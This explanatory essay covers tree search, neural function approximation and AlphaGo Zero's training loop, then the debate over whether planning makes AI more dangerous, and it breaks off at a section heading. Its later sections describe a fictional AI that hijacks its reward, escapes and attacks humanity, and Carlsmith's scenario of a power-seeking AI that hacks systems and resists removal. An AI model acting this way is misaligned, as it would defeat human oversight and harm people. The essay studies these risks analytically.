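# Tree Search, Learned Function Approximation, and Whether an Agent's Mechanism Matters for Judging Its Capability

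## How tree search and learned functions choose an action

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that repeatedly takes in information about its situation and picks an action to bring about some result. Chess programs and human chess players are both agents. Broadly, agents can choose actions in two ways. The first is tree search, in which the agent uses a model of the world to simulate the consequences of each option some way ahead, then takes the option that turns out best. It is called tree search because the possible futures branch like a tree. The second is function approximation, in which the agent applies a function, learned from past cases, that goes straight from the situation to an action. Today that function is usually a neural network. People and machines use both methods, which psychologists call model-based and model-free choice.

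AI risk researchers disagree about whether the difference between tree search and learned functions matters. Some hold that only an agent's results count, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. Others think that planning adds a danger of its own, and some doubt that a learned network can plan well enough to be a concern. The debate is hard to follow without knowing how these mechanisms work. Board games are the best place to learn this, since their rules are exact and researchers have published detailed descriptions of the leading programs.

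### States, actions, policies and values

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Murphy (2024) sets it out at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. A state, written s, is the situation the agent is in. In chess, the state is the placement of the pieces plus facts the board doesn't show, such as whose turn it is and whether the king has moved. An action, written a, is something the agent can do in that state. A policy, written π, is a rule that takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action.

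Value is the slightly harder idea. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, if it keeps following its policy:

V_π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + R(s₁,a₁) + … + R(s_T,a_T) ], starting from s₀ = s, with π choosing every action

R is the reward at each step, and E is the average over any randomness. In a board game the only reward comes at the end, so the value of a position is the expected result. If we ignore draws and score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the value is the chance of winning. The subscript π shows that the value depends on the agent's policy. The same position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one, because the strong player will follow it up better. Actions also have a value, Q(s,a), which is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π.

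A tree search is also a policy, because it takes in a state and returns an action. It runs a new computation for each decision. Murphy calls this decision-time planning and contrasts it with methods that learn a single policy in advance for every situation.

### Minimax, and why it explodes

Suppose a program has two legal moves, A and B, and a value network, which is a neural network that estimates how good a position is. The network estimates the program's chance of winning at 0.60 after A and 0.50 after B. The opponent has two possible replies to each move, and the same network can rate the resulting positions.

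| Move | Network's rating | After the opponent's weaker reply | After the opponent's stronger reply | Value from a two-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A program that chooses by the network's first ratings plays A, but one that looks one reply further plays B. It assumes that the opponent is also trying to win and will answer A with the reply that leaves the program at 0.30. It therefore values A at 0.30, while no reply to B leaves it below 0.50.

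*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) shows how a computer can choose moves by minimax. Let f(P) be the estimated value of a position P. The program picks the move that maximises the minimum of f over the opponent's replies. To look further ahead, it alternates max and min, one for each player's turn (max min max min f), and works backwards from the last position in each line of play to the current move.

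Looking further ahead helps even though the same fallible network rates the positions at the bottom of the tree. Shannon explained that ratings are more reliable in quiet positions, so it is better to play out the captures before rating what is left. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's queen back, a formula that counts pieces will give White a high score, but that score means nothing until the exchange is over. Move A in the example could be such a capture. Errors in the ratings at the bottom still affect the search. If 0.30 is a bad estimate, the program has wrongly rejected a good move.

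The number of lines of play that minimax must examine grows exponentially with search depth. A tree with b options at each step and a depth of d steps has about b^d endpoints. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical chess position at about 30, so one move by each side gives 30 × 30 = 900 lines. Two moves by each side, or four half-moves, give 30⁴ = 810,000. Three moves each give roughly a billion, and a machine that rated one position every microsecond would need more than 16 minutes to choose a single move by looking that far ahead. Calculating a typical 40-move game to the end would involve about 10¹²⁰ lines, and Shannon estimated that the machine would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. For Go, Parr's university lecture slides, *Tree Search*, give around 200 moves per turn, so four half-moves already produce 1.6 billion lines.

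A program can shrink the tree in two ways. It can make the tree shallower, by stopping early and estimating the value of the position it has reached, or narrower, by leaving moves out. Shannon's estimate gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move.

The program can skip some replies and still always get the same answer as a full search. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program in the example looks at B first and finds it worth 0.50. It then turns to A and happens to start with the reply that leads to 0.30. It can stop looking at A there, because the opponent can choose that reply, so A can't be worth more than 0.30.

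Other ways of skipping moves risk missing a good one. Shannon wanted a program to follow up checks, captures and threats and skip moves that looked pointless, but he warned that moves that look bad at first are often very strong. Strong human players also skip a great many moves. Shannon describes an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, examined 16 variations and 44 positions in all before choosing a move.

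Search also has practical drawbacks, which Parr lists. It needs an accurate simulator. Game rules provide one, but outside games there often isn't one. Search also needs time before every action, and it may waste effort by planning from scratch each time.

### Fitting a function to examples

Shannon also considered a machine that would not search. It would look up the current position in a "dictionary" that gave the right move for every possible chess position. He said these moves could come from a full calculation or from a chess master, but he dismissed the idea because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions.

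A neural network can approximate that dictionary at a tolerable size. It is a long formula, arranged in layers, with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies and adds them, applies a simple non-linear step, and passes the results on. A training program adjusts the parameters, so nobody has to enter a move for each position. It does this until the formula gives good outputs on a large set of examples, in the hope that the formula will also give good outputs on positions outside the set.

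To adjust the network's parameters, the training program runs the network on an example and compares the output with the desired answer. A formula called the loss expresses the difference as a single number. The program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, and changes every parameter slightly in that direction. Over millions of examples, this process, called gradient descent, gradually brings the outputs closer to the targets.

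In the earlier example with moves A and B, the network rated A at 0.60 and the search found it to be worth 0.30. With the search's value as the target, the squared error is (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.09. After enough nudges, the network's rating of A might fall to 0.35, which reduces the squared error to 0.0025, while its rating of B stays near 0.50. A program that picks the move the network rates highest would then play B, as the two-step search does, without examining any replies.

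That is amortized planning. The programmers run the planning once, during training, and afterwards the network gives approximately the planner's answer with a fraction of the computation. Since all positions share the same weights, the correction to A also shifts the ratings of other positions. This shift is useful generalisation when those positions resemble A in the way that matters, but it introduces a new error when they only look similar.

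Choosing a move with a value network also requires the rules of the game, which determine the position each move leads to, so that the network can rate it. A policy network skips this step by taking the current position and outputting a probability for every move. DeepMind used both kinds of network in AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, fully describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which merges the two networks into one. This network takes in the stones on the board over the last eight turns and outputs 362 move probabilities (361 points and a pass) and one number for the value.

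### What one forward pass can and cannot do

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and its length is fixed. The larger of the two AlphaGo Zero networks has 79 layers in its main body and a few more for each output. Every position goes through the same layers, whether the move is an obvious recapture or part of a difficult fight. Unlike a tree search, a single pass can't take longer on a hard position. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to make a decision after its training is over, and a forward pass on its own provides no way to adjust it.

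Each layer does a huge number of operations at once, but a pass allows only a limited number of operations in sequence, each using the result of the last. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that this could limit planning. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems can be solved quickly step by step but not by a computation that runs many operations in parallel and few in sequence. If they are right, a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one pass.

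The sharpest results concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers and constant numerical precision can, in one pass, solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. It is hard for such a transformer to compose a long series of permutations, as in the street game of following a pea under shuffled cups. A person can follow the pea by tracking one swap at a time, but would find it much harder to take in all the swaps at once.

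The same paper proves that the limit no longer applies once the model can write down intermediate steps and read them back in, a technique called chain of thought. The model runs through its layers again for each step it writes. With T steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a 2026 survey that reviews these proofs, therefore treats the length of a model's output as a computational resource. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an experimental counterpart from 2021. Researchers trained a language model with 6 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, and it got 20.6% of them right when it wrote out its working. When they trained it to give the answer straight away, it got 5.2%.

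There is reason to be cautious about relying on the theorems, because they describe what happens as problems grow without limit, and a Go board stays at 19 by 19. They don't rule out a large enough network storing Shannon's whole dictionary, or a 79-layer network looking ahead a modest amount.

How well a network of a given size plays a given game is an empirical question, but one detail of AlphaGo Zero's training fits the theory. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board. Silver and colleagues were surprised that their program mastered them only late in training. A ladder is easy to read one stone at a time, but a network with a fixed stack of layers has to judge the whole sequence at once.

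### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax searches every line that it can't rule out, while Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) mostly searches the moves that look promising so far. According to Parr's slides, Go programs had made little progress for decades until MCTS arrived in 2006. The idea comes from a gambling problem in which a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best and machines that have had too few tries to judge. MCTS treats each position as a row of slot machines, with one machine per move.

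The search consists of many short simulations, each adding one new position to the tree. For every move a from a position s, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), an average value Q(s,a), and a prior probability P(s,a), which the policy network assigns to the move before any search. AlphaGo Zero goes through four stages.

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. The score is

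   Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√(ΣN)/(1+N(s,a))

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.

2. Expand. The program adds the new position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move.

3. Evaluate. One forward pass gives the priors for those moves and a value for the position.

4. Back up. The program returns along the path it took, adds one to each visit count, and works the new value into each average.

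The first term of the score favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited. The bonus shrinks as the search visits a move more often, and grows slowly while it visits other moves.

Suppose c is 1, and the policy network gives A a prior of 0.70 and B a prior of 0.30. An unvisited move starts with a Q of 0.50, the midpoint of the scale. (AlphaGo Zero scores positions from −1 to +1 and starts at 0, which is also the midpoint.) Neither move has been visited before the first simulation, so assume it tries A, which has the higher prior. The network rates the resulting position at 0.60, so A now has one visit and an average of 0.60.

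In the second simulation, A scores 0.60 + 0.70 × 1/2 = 0.95 and B scores 0.50 + 0.30 × 1/1 = 0.80, so the program selects A again. The position after A is already in the tree, so the program next selects a reply from the opponent's point of view. Suppose the priors favour the stronger reply. The program expands the position after that reply, and the network rates it at 0.30 for the player choosing between A and B. The program then passes this value back up the tree, which raises A's visit count to 2 and lowers its average to (0.60 + 0.30)/2 = 0.45.

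That changes the third simulation. A now scores 0.45 + 0.70 × √2/3, or about 0.78, and B scores 0.50 + 0.30 × √2, or about 0.92, so the program tries B. If the ratings at the bottom of the tree stay the same, B will have received about 90% of the visits after 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero ran for each move in training. The program plays the move with the most visits, which would be B.

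Unlike minimax, MCTS averages values, so A's value never falls to exactly 0.30. The early 0.60 and occasional visits to the weaker reply stay in the average, though their weight keeps shrinking. Parr mentions a proof that a related selection rule converges on the right values if the exploration constant is large enough, but adds that the search may need exponentially many steps.

Earlier versions of MCTS had no value network. They rated a new position by the results of rollouts, or playouts, which are fast, partly random games played from that position to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts. Some people object to calling a search without random playouts "Monte Carlo", but the name is still used.

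### How AlphaGo Zero joins the two

In AlphaGo Zero, the search also helps improve the network. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself with the aid of search. The training program updates the network on those games, and the search uses the improved network in the next round (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

In each position of a self-play game the program runs its 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and records the share of visits that each move received. Call these shares π, since they amount to a policy. When the game ends, it also records the winner, z. Each position then becomes a training example with two targets, and the loss is

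l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's value v towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities p towards the search's visit shares. The third discourages large weights, to keep the network from fitting noise in the data (its c is unrelated to the c in the selection rule). In the running example, the network started with probabilities of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, and the search's visit shares were about 0.09 and 0.91. As the network's probabilities approach those shares, the second term falls from about 1.13 to about 0.30. The policy network then gives B the higher probability before any search begins.

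*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the same scheme, with the tree search as an expert and the network as an apprentice that imitates it. A search finds strong moves in one position but, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, learns nothing that carries over to a different position, whereas a network generalises. According to *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (2019), the network produces an answer in a fixed amount of time, and the search can use extra time to improve on it.

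The search keeps improving along with the network because it uses the network. When the network improves, the search starts from better priors and ratings and gets further in the same 1,600 simulations. Progress slows when the search finds little left to correct, or when the network can't copy the corrections. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) interprets a single round mathematically. In this reading, the selection rule approximately solves the problem of raising the policy's expected value, with a penalty for straying from what the network already recommends. Each search therefore produces a policy a limited distance from the network's current one, and training moves the network to that new policy.

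The results of finished games give the training loop a check that is independent of the network's estimates, because the rules of Go determine who won. A network trained only on its own ratings could become more and more confident in a mistake.

To reach a wider variety of positions, the program picks the first 30 moves of each self-play game at random, in proportion to their visit counts, instead of always playing the most-visited move. It also adds random noise to the priors at the root of every search. Over three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. A new network took over generating these games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current network.

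DeepMind then generalised the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, kept the loss and the loop but dropped the qualifying match, so a single network updates continually. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that new games only have to be slightly better than those already in the training data, and that older games drop out as new ones come in.

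### Most strong programs are hybrids

Parr's slides call the choice between search and value function approximation a "false dichotomy", because practical systems search to some depth and then estimate the value of the positions they reach. Murphy describes AlphaZero's policy output as controlling the breadth of the search tree and its value output as controlling the depth.

This is also true of older programs. Stockfish, the champion chess program that AlphaZero played in 2017, used alpha-beta search, but it rated positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, whose weights its programmers had tuned partly by hand and partly by automatic methods. The two programs divided their computation differently between search and evaluation. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second with a function that needed little computation, while AlphaZero examined 80 thousand with one that needed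 much more. The model of the world can also be a learned function. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches with a network that predicts rewards, values and good moves, whereas AlphaZero relies on the rules of the game.

To find out what each component contributes, researchers switch one off and measure the change in playing strength, usually in Elo ratings. If two players have ratings R_a and R_b, the expected score of the first (counting a draw as half a win) is

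1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91. The expected score depends only on the difference between ratings, so a rating means little outside the pool of players that produced it.

AlphaGo Zero makes this kind of test simple because its operator can switch the search off. With the search running, it is a full planner. If it instead plays whichever move the network gives the highest probability, it is a purely learned function with the same weights, and it plays much worse. The distinction between searching and reacting therefore applies to components as well as to whole agents, and a single program can do either, depending on how many simulations its operator allows.

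## The view that only an agent's competence matters for its danger

Some people think a machine's danger depends on what it can reliably bring about, and that it doesn't matter whether it does so by search or by a learned function. Similarly, if DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network further, until it played as well without search as it now does with search, its opponents would lose as often as before.

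### The argument step by step

1. An agent affects the world only through its actions.
2. If two agents act alike in every situation they meet, they have the same effects.
3. An agent that searches and an agent that applies a learned function could act alike in every situation they meet.
4. If they do, they cause the same harm, and it makes no difference which method produced the actions.

"Actions" has to cover all of the agent's outputs and their timing. A chess program that finds the winning move after its clock has run out loses the game. If a program displays the lines it is considering, the display is also an output, since it gives the operator a chance to step in.

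The words "every situation they meet" are also important. In the previous section's example, a two-step search and a trained network both play B instead of A, but that is only one position. To have the same effects, the two programs must agree in every position that comes up in use, including positions that nobody tested. The operator must also leave the settings alone, because a search that gets more time may choose different moves.

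Someone can accept every step of the argument while denying that machines are conscious, understand anything or "really" plan.

People who take this view usually talk about competence, meaning how reliably an agent brings about a result across a stated range of situations, whatever produces its behaviour. Equally competent agents need not behave identically. Two chess players with the same rating should do equally well against the same opposition, though they may play quite different moves. But agents that are equally good at one thing can also differ in the harm they do along the way. Two trading programs could earn the same profit, one by spotting underpriced shares and the other by spreading false rumours.

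### Fake plans and conscious machines

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) gives a vivid version of the argument. A researcher trains an AI system to earn reward on a huge range of tasks. The system reads a web page about "Clippy", an AI that turns against people in order to make paperclips, and starts to suspect that it is Clippy. It works out that it would get more reward by seizing control of its own reward than it has from anything so far. It escapes through a badly written website, spreads to about a billion devices and attacks humanity.

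In the middle of the disaster, the narrator concedes everything a sceptic might say. The narrator grants that the machine isn't conscious and that its thinking is only interpolation, or filling in answers between data points it has memorised. When it plans, "it would be more accurate to say it fake-plans", but the narrator adds in brackets that the deaths are real.

Branwen's story is a good reply to someone who merely refuses to call what a machine does a "plan", because the victims die whatever we call it. But a sceptic who talks about interpolation may be predicting that the machine will fail when it faces something unlike its training data. The story doesn't answer that prediction, because Branwen assumes that the machine succeeds.

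Clippy also uses search, so it is not a pure case of a learned function either. After its escape it has many computers joined by slow connections. This setup is poor for training a new network but good for search, so Clippy uses it to simulate possible futures. Branwen suggests that each tenfold increase in computing power might add about 200 Elo points, enough to raise an even chance of winning to about 75%. The machine that "fake-plans" therefore runs a tree search in the ordinary sense, and the narrator's concession concerns the word rather than the mechanism.

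In *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford quoted at length, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the main concern was not consciousness but "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant expected utility, or how well the results of the decisions score on average against the objective that the designer specified. This definition doesn't depend on how the system reaches its decisions.

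Russell worries about competence in pursuit of the wrong objective. Competence isn't dangerous by itself. He pointed out that when a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. An automatic car whose only objective is a short journey time would drive as fast as it could, no matter how much fuel it used or how uncomfortable the ride was. The better the system is at its task, the worse this problem gets. So the claim that only competence matters is best read as applying to agents with the same objective.

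In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a thought experiment about consciousness. You read the code of a program and find that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Then someone tells you that running the code also creates a conscious mind. Your prediction stays the same, because you got it from the code. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

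The example rules out consciousness as a factor, but it doesn't show that mechanism is irrelevant. Its program is a planner by stipulation, and the person who predicts the disaster does so by examining how the program works.

Elsewhere in the book, Russell comes closer to the full competence view. He imagines a cyclist riding downhill without brakes who can hit one wall at 10 miles per hour or another, further down, at 20. Choosing the slower crash maximises expected utility, though the cyclist probably does no calculation. Russell therefore calls maximising expected utility "a purely external description" of a rational agent. He leaves open whether an agent needs purposeful planning to be intelligent.

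### What "just function approximation" leaves open

People who doubt that neural networks are dangerous sometimes say that a network is just function approximation. This accurately describes training. Nobody writes a goal or a plan into the network, and a good fit on the training examples doesn't guarantee good outputs on other inputs.

However, a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, and there may be many ways to compute it. Even a minimax search to a fixed depth is a function in this sense. Calling a network a function approximator therefore leaves open whether it recalls stored answers or works through a series of steps.

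The phrase also leaves open how good the outputs are, which depends on what the network approximates and how closely. If AlphaGo Zero's network copied the choices of its search perfectly, it would play the same moves without searching. Similarly, a network that closely approximated a skilled fraudster's emails would deceive about as many people as the fraudster does. To show that such a network is harmless, a sceptic would need evidence that the approximation is poor where it could do harm.

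### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block presents an extreme case of the separation of behaviour from mechanism. He describes a machine designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

An hour-long test allows only finitely many typed conversations. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which everything one side says makes sense, and record them on tape. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.

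In another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say. Block calls this machine a tree-searcher, but it only follows a branch that the programmers wrote. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it never simulates or compares outcomes.

Either machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If one makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He extends the example to a robot with a stored response to everything it could see or hear. Such a robot is possible in principle, he argues, because senses with limited resolution can deliver only a finite number of different inputs in a given time.

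Block argues that the same behaviour can be intelligent in one system and unintelligent in another. Even if he is right, the competence view could still hold, because he is asking what deserves to be called intelligent, and the competence view is about how an agent affects the world.

In one of Block's own examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones needs no talent for chess to do this, but a grandmaster who loses still loses to Jones, and loses any money he bet on the game. Likewise, if the programmers stored a set of responses for robbing a bank, Block's robot would cost the bank as much as a human robber who did exactly the same things.

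Some philosophers also dispute what Block says about intelligence, though the bank's losses are the same whoever is right. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

### Why a machine that people can build has to generalise

Block himself raises a practical problem with his machine, which is its size. He cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version needs far fewer entries because it branches only when the judge speaks, but with 50 remarks from the judge it would still have 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

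Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't help anyone use the table to reason about danger, because only machines that can exist can hurt people. Block also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to an 850-word vocabulary or letting the machine sometimes lose track of the conversation, as people do. He concedes that these changes only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

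A competent system that people can build must therefore generalise to situations for which nobody stored an answer, and its mechanism determines what it does in those situations. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that a language model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new sums.

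Three programs that add two whole numbers show how much can depend on this. The first looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The second adds digit by digit and carries. The third does the same but reads only the last two digits of each number. All three give the same answer for every sum in the table. For 347 + 589, the first has no entry, the second gives 936, and the third adds 47 + 89 and gives 136.

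A single network can contain more than one such method. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network developed a general way of doing the sums, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with its results on new sums until a later phase of training removed those answers. Memorised and calculated answers look the same on the training problems, so we can't tell from a perfect score on those problems which method the network used.

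None of this refutes the argument in numbered steps. If the three adding programs are never given a number above 99, their users have no reason to care which one they have. Knowing the mechanism becomes useful for predicting what a system will do in an untested situation.

Russell's description of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, illustrates this. It swims for longer when it senses glucose increasing and tumbles more when it senses glucose decreasing, which is enough for it to find food. But if every trail of glucose led to phenol, which is poisonous to it, the bacterium would still follow them. Someone who knew the chemistry could predict this without running the experiment, but someone who had only watched the bacterium feed might not expect it.

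### Competence by unfamiliar means

Treating mechanism as evidence can lead us to wrongly distrust a mechanism just because it differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that when a language model does as well as people or better, but in a different way, the difference shows that its method isn't general. They reply that a model could learn an addition algorithm no human uses and still outperform people at addition. A method's generality depends on whether it carries over to new cases.

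Chess supports them. Stockfish examines vastly more positions than a human master does, but nobody concludes that it can't play chess.

Block agrees with them on this point, even though he thinks mechanism matters. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our academic journals and behave just as we do, but whose minds process information differently. He says it would be crude human chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out at least one kind of processing, the retrieval of stored replies, but he doesn't require intelligent beings to think as we do.

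Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that it may be right to measure language models by how people think, since human minds are the only undisputed examples of thinking with language and the models learn from text that people wrote. They accept human abilities as a starting point for investigation, but not as a list of requirements. They argue that experiments should determine whether a model has an ability, and they warn against building facts about human implementation into the definition of that ability.

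They also warn against reading too much into failure. In one study, people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Computing time can make a similar difference. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it answers. The researchers gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model's top answer was "jars". After more repetitions with the same weights, it was "glow sticks", the correct answer. An ability that a test missed still matters when judging danger, because a later user may supply the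 examples or the computing time needed to produce it.

Millière and Rathkopf show that an unfamiliar method doesn't prove a system incompetent. But their example of the table of sums makes clear that a system can score well on a test without a general method. A critic can therefore accept everything they say about chauvinism and still suspect that a particular model has memorised its answers.

### Behaviour is only ever a sample

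The competence view is weakest in practice, because it concerns every situation an agent will meet and testers see only some of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on Millière and Rathkopf's account of bias, warns that a single success or failure doesn't show whether an agent has an ability. Block similarly noted that a machine might pass the Turing test by accident.

He also discusses a real program that shows how misleading a small sample can be. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, about 200 lines of code in one version, looked for key words and returned stock replies. If the user mentioned a father, it might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of him. The program fooled people remarkably well in short conversations, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. It rarely fooled people for long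 if they set out to test what it could do.

A tester who uses a sample of an agent's behaviour to draw conclusions about its untested behaviour has to assume something about how the agent generalises, and how it generalises depends on its mechanism. The most harmful situations are also the hardest to include in the sample, because nobody can safely give an agent a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would.

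## The view that planning makes an agent more dangerous

Some researchers accept that a machine does harm only through its actions but still think planning adds a danger of its own. They want to predict what a machine will do with opportunities it hasn't had yet, and they argue that a machine that simulates the future may find uses for those opportunities that a machine running on habit would miss. Joe Carlsmith and Ben Garfinkel disagreed about this in an exchange that began in 2021, partly because they meant different things by "planning".

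### Carlsmith's planning condition

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He was worried about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining power over people, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

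The planning condition places few requirements on a system's mechanism. A planner uses a model of how its actions lead to outcomes, and picks actions whose outcomes rate highly on some criteria. A system meets the condition if what it does is close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. It needn't have an explicit formula for its objective or plan all the time.

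By this standard AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero are planners, while thermostats and balls rolling downhill are not. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar carries out long, flexible strategies, but he couldn't tell whether it represents their distant consequences. AlphaGo is a planner without strategic awareness, because its model of the world contains only a Go board.

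Carlsmith needs the planning condition for an argument called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any objective, so a planner with a faulty objective has a reason to pursue them even if nobody gave it a desire for power. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. The harm is limited, but the system would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to work out how to keep that town supplied, or resisted attempts to remove it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes this kind of power-seeking as a leading reason for concern about existential risk.

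### Garfinkel's two versions of AlphaGo

Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report by answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Carlsmith published the answers with his own replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Garfinkel's probabilities for the six steps of the argument multiply to 0.4%. He thought he and Carlsmith disagreed mainly about whether safe planners would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance and Garfinkel 15%. Garfinkel was somewhat sympathetic to the idea that planning substantially raises the risk, but he was confused about why it would.

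Garfinkel's review described planning as a way of improving a policy. An agent can test a different policy by trying it in the world or by simulating it. People call it planning when the agent improves its policy through simulation that is in some sense inside the agent. Garfinkel therefore couldn't see how a feedforward network, which passes its input through its layers once without loops, could plan after training, however large it was. Carlsmith replied that such a network could still run simulations while computing its output and use them to decide.

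In the comments under the published reviews, Garfinkel compared two versions of AlphaGo that had finished training. One uses Monte Carlo tree search, and the other plays the move its network recommends. He said the version with search is planning, because it simulates where different moves lead and uses the results to choose better ones. He saw no sense in which the network alone does this. With enough training it might play as well as people, but it would not be thinking as they do when they work through a position. Giving it more time on a difficult turn also doesn't produce a better move.

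Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 65%. He agreed that the network alone probably doesn't run very detailed simulations, but thought that it could, for all anyone knew. He expected it to start simulating eventually if DeepMind kept making it bigger and training it for longer, because the simplest circuit that scored highly in training would be one that ran simulations.

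Garfinkel doubted that, because planning tends to take many steps in sequence and he thought eight layers were far too few. He now allowed that a network might plan in a looser sense within one forward pass, but only if it had a huge number of layers, and he wasn't sure that larger networks would tend to develop this ability.

Kokotajlo conceded the point about eight layers. He noted that people often think for seconds or minutes, at roughly 100 sequential steps per second, so ten seconds of thought would be about a thousand steps. Eight is too low for AlphaGo Zero, whose larger network has 79 layers, but by this rough measure 79 steps is still less than a second of human thought.

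Gwern Branwen, who wrote the story about Clippy, thought Garfinkel was overestimating how much a network would need. He said that a search gets much of its benefit from the first few positions it examines, and that programmers can deepen a network without adding parameters by running the same layers several times. He also cited experiments in which Andy Jones had found that a moderate amount of extra training could replace search. However, a network could play as well as a search without containing one, if it had learned shortcuts that lead to the same moves. Branwen's reply therefore supports Garfinkel's own remark that a network could match human play without planning, but leaves open whether Kokotajlo was right about what happens inside the network.

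### Strict and loose planning

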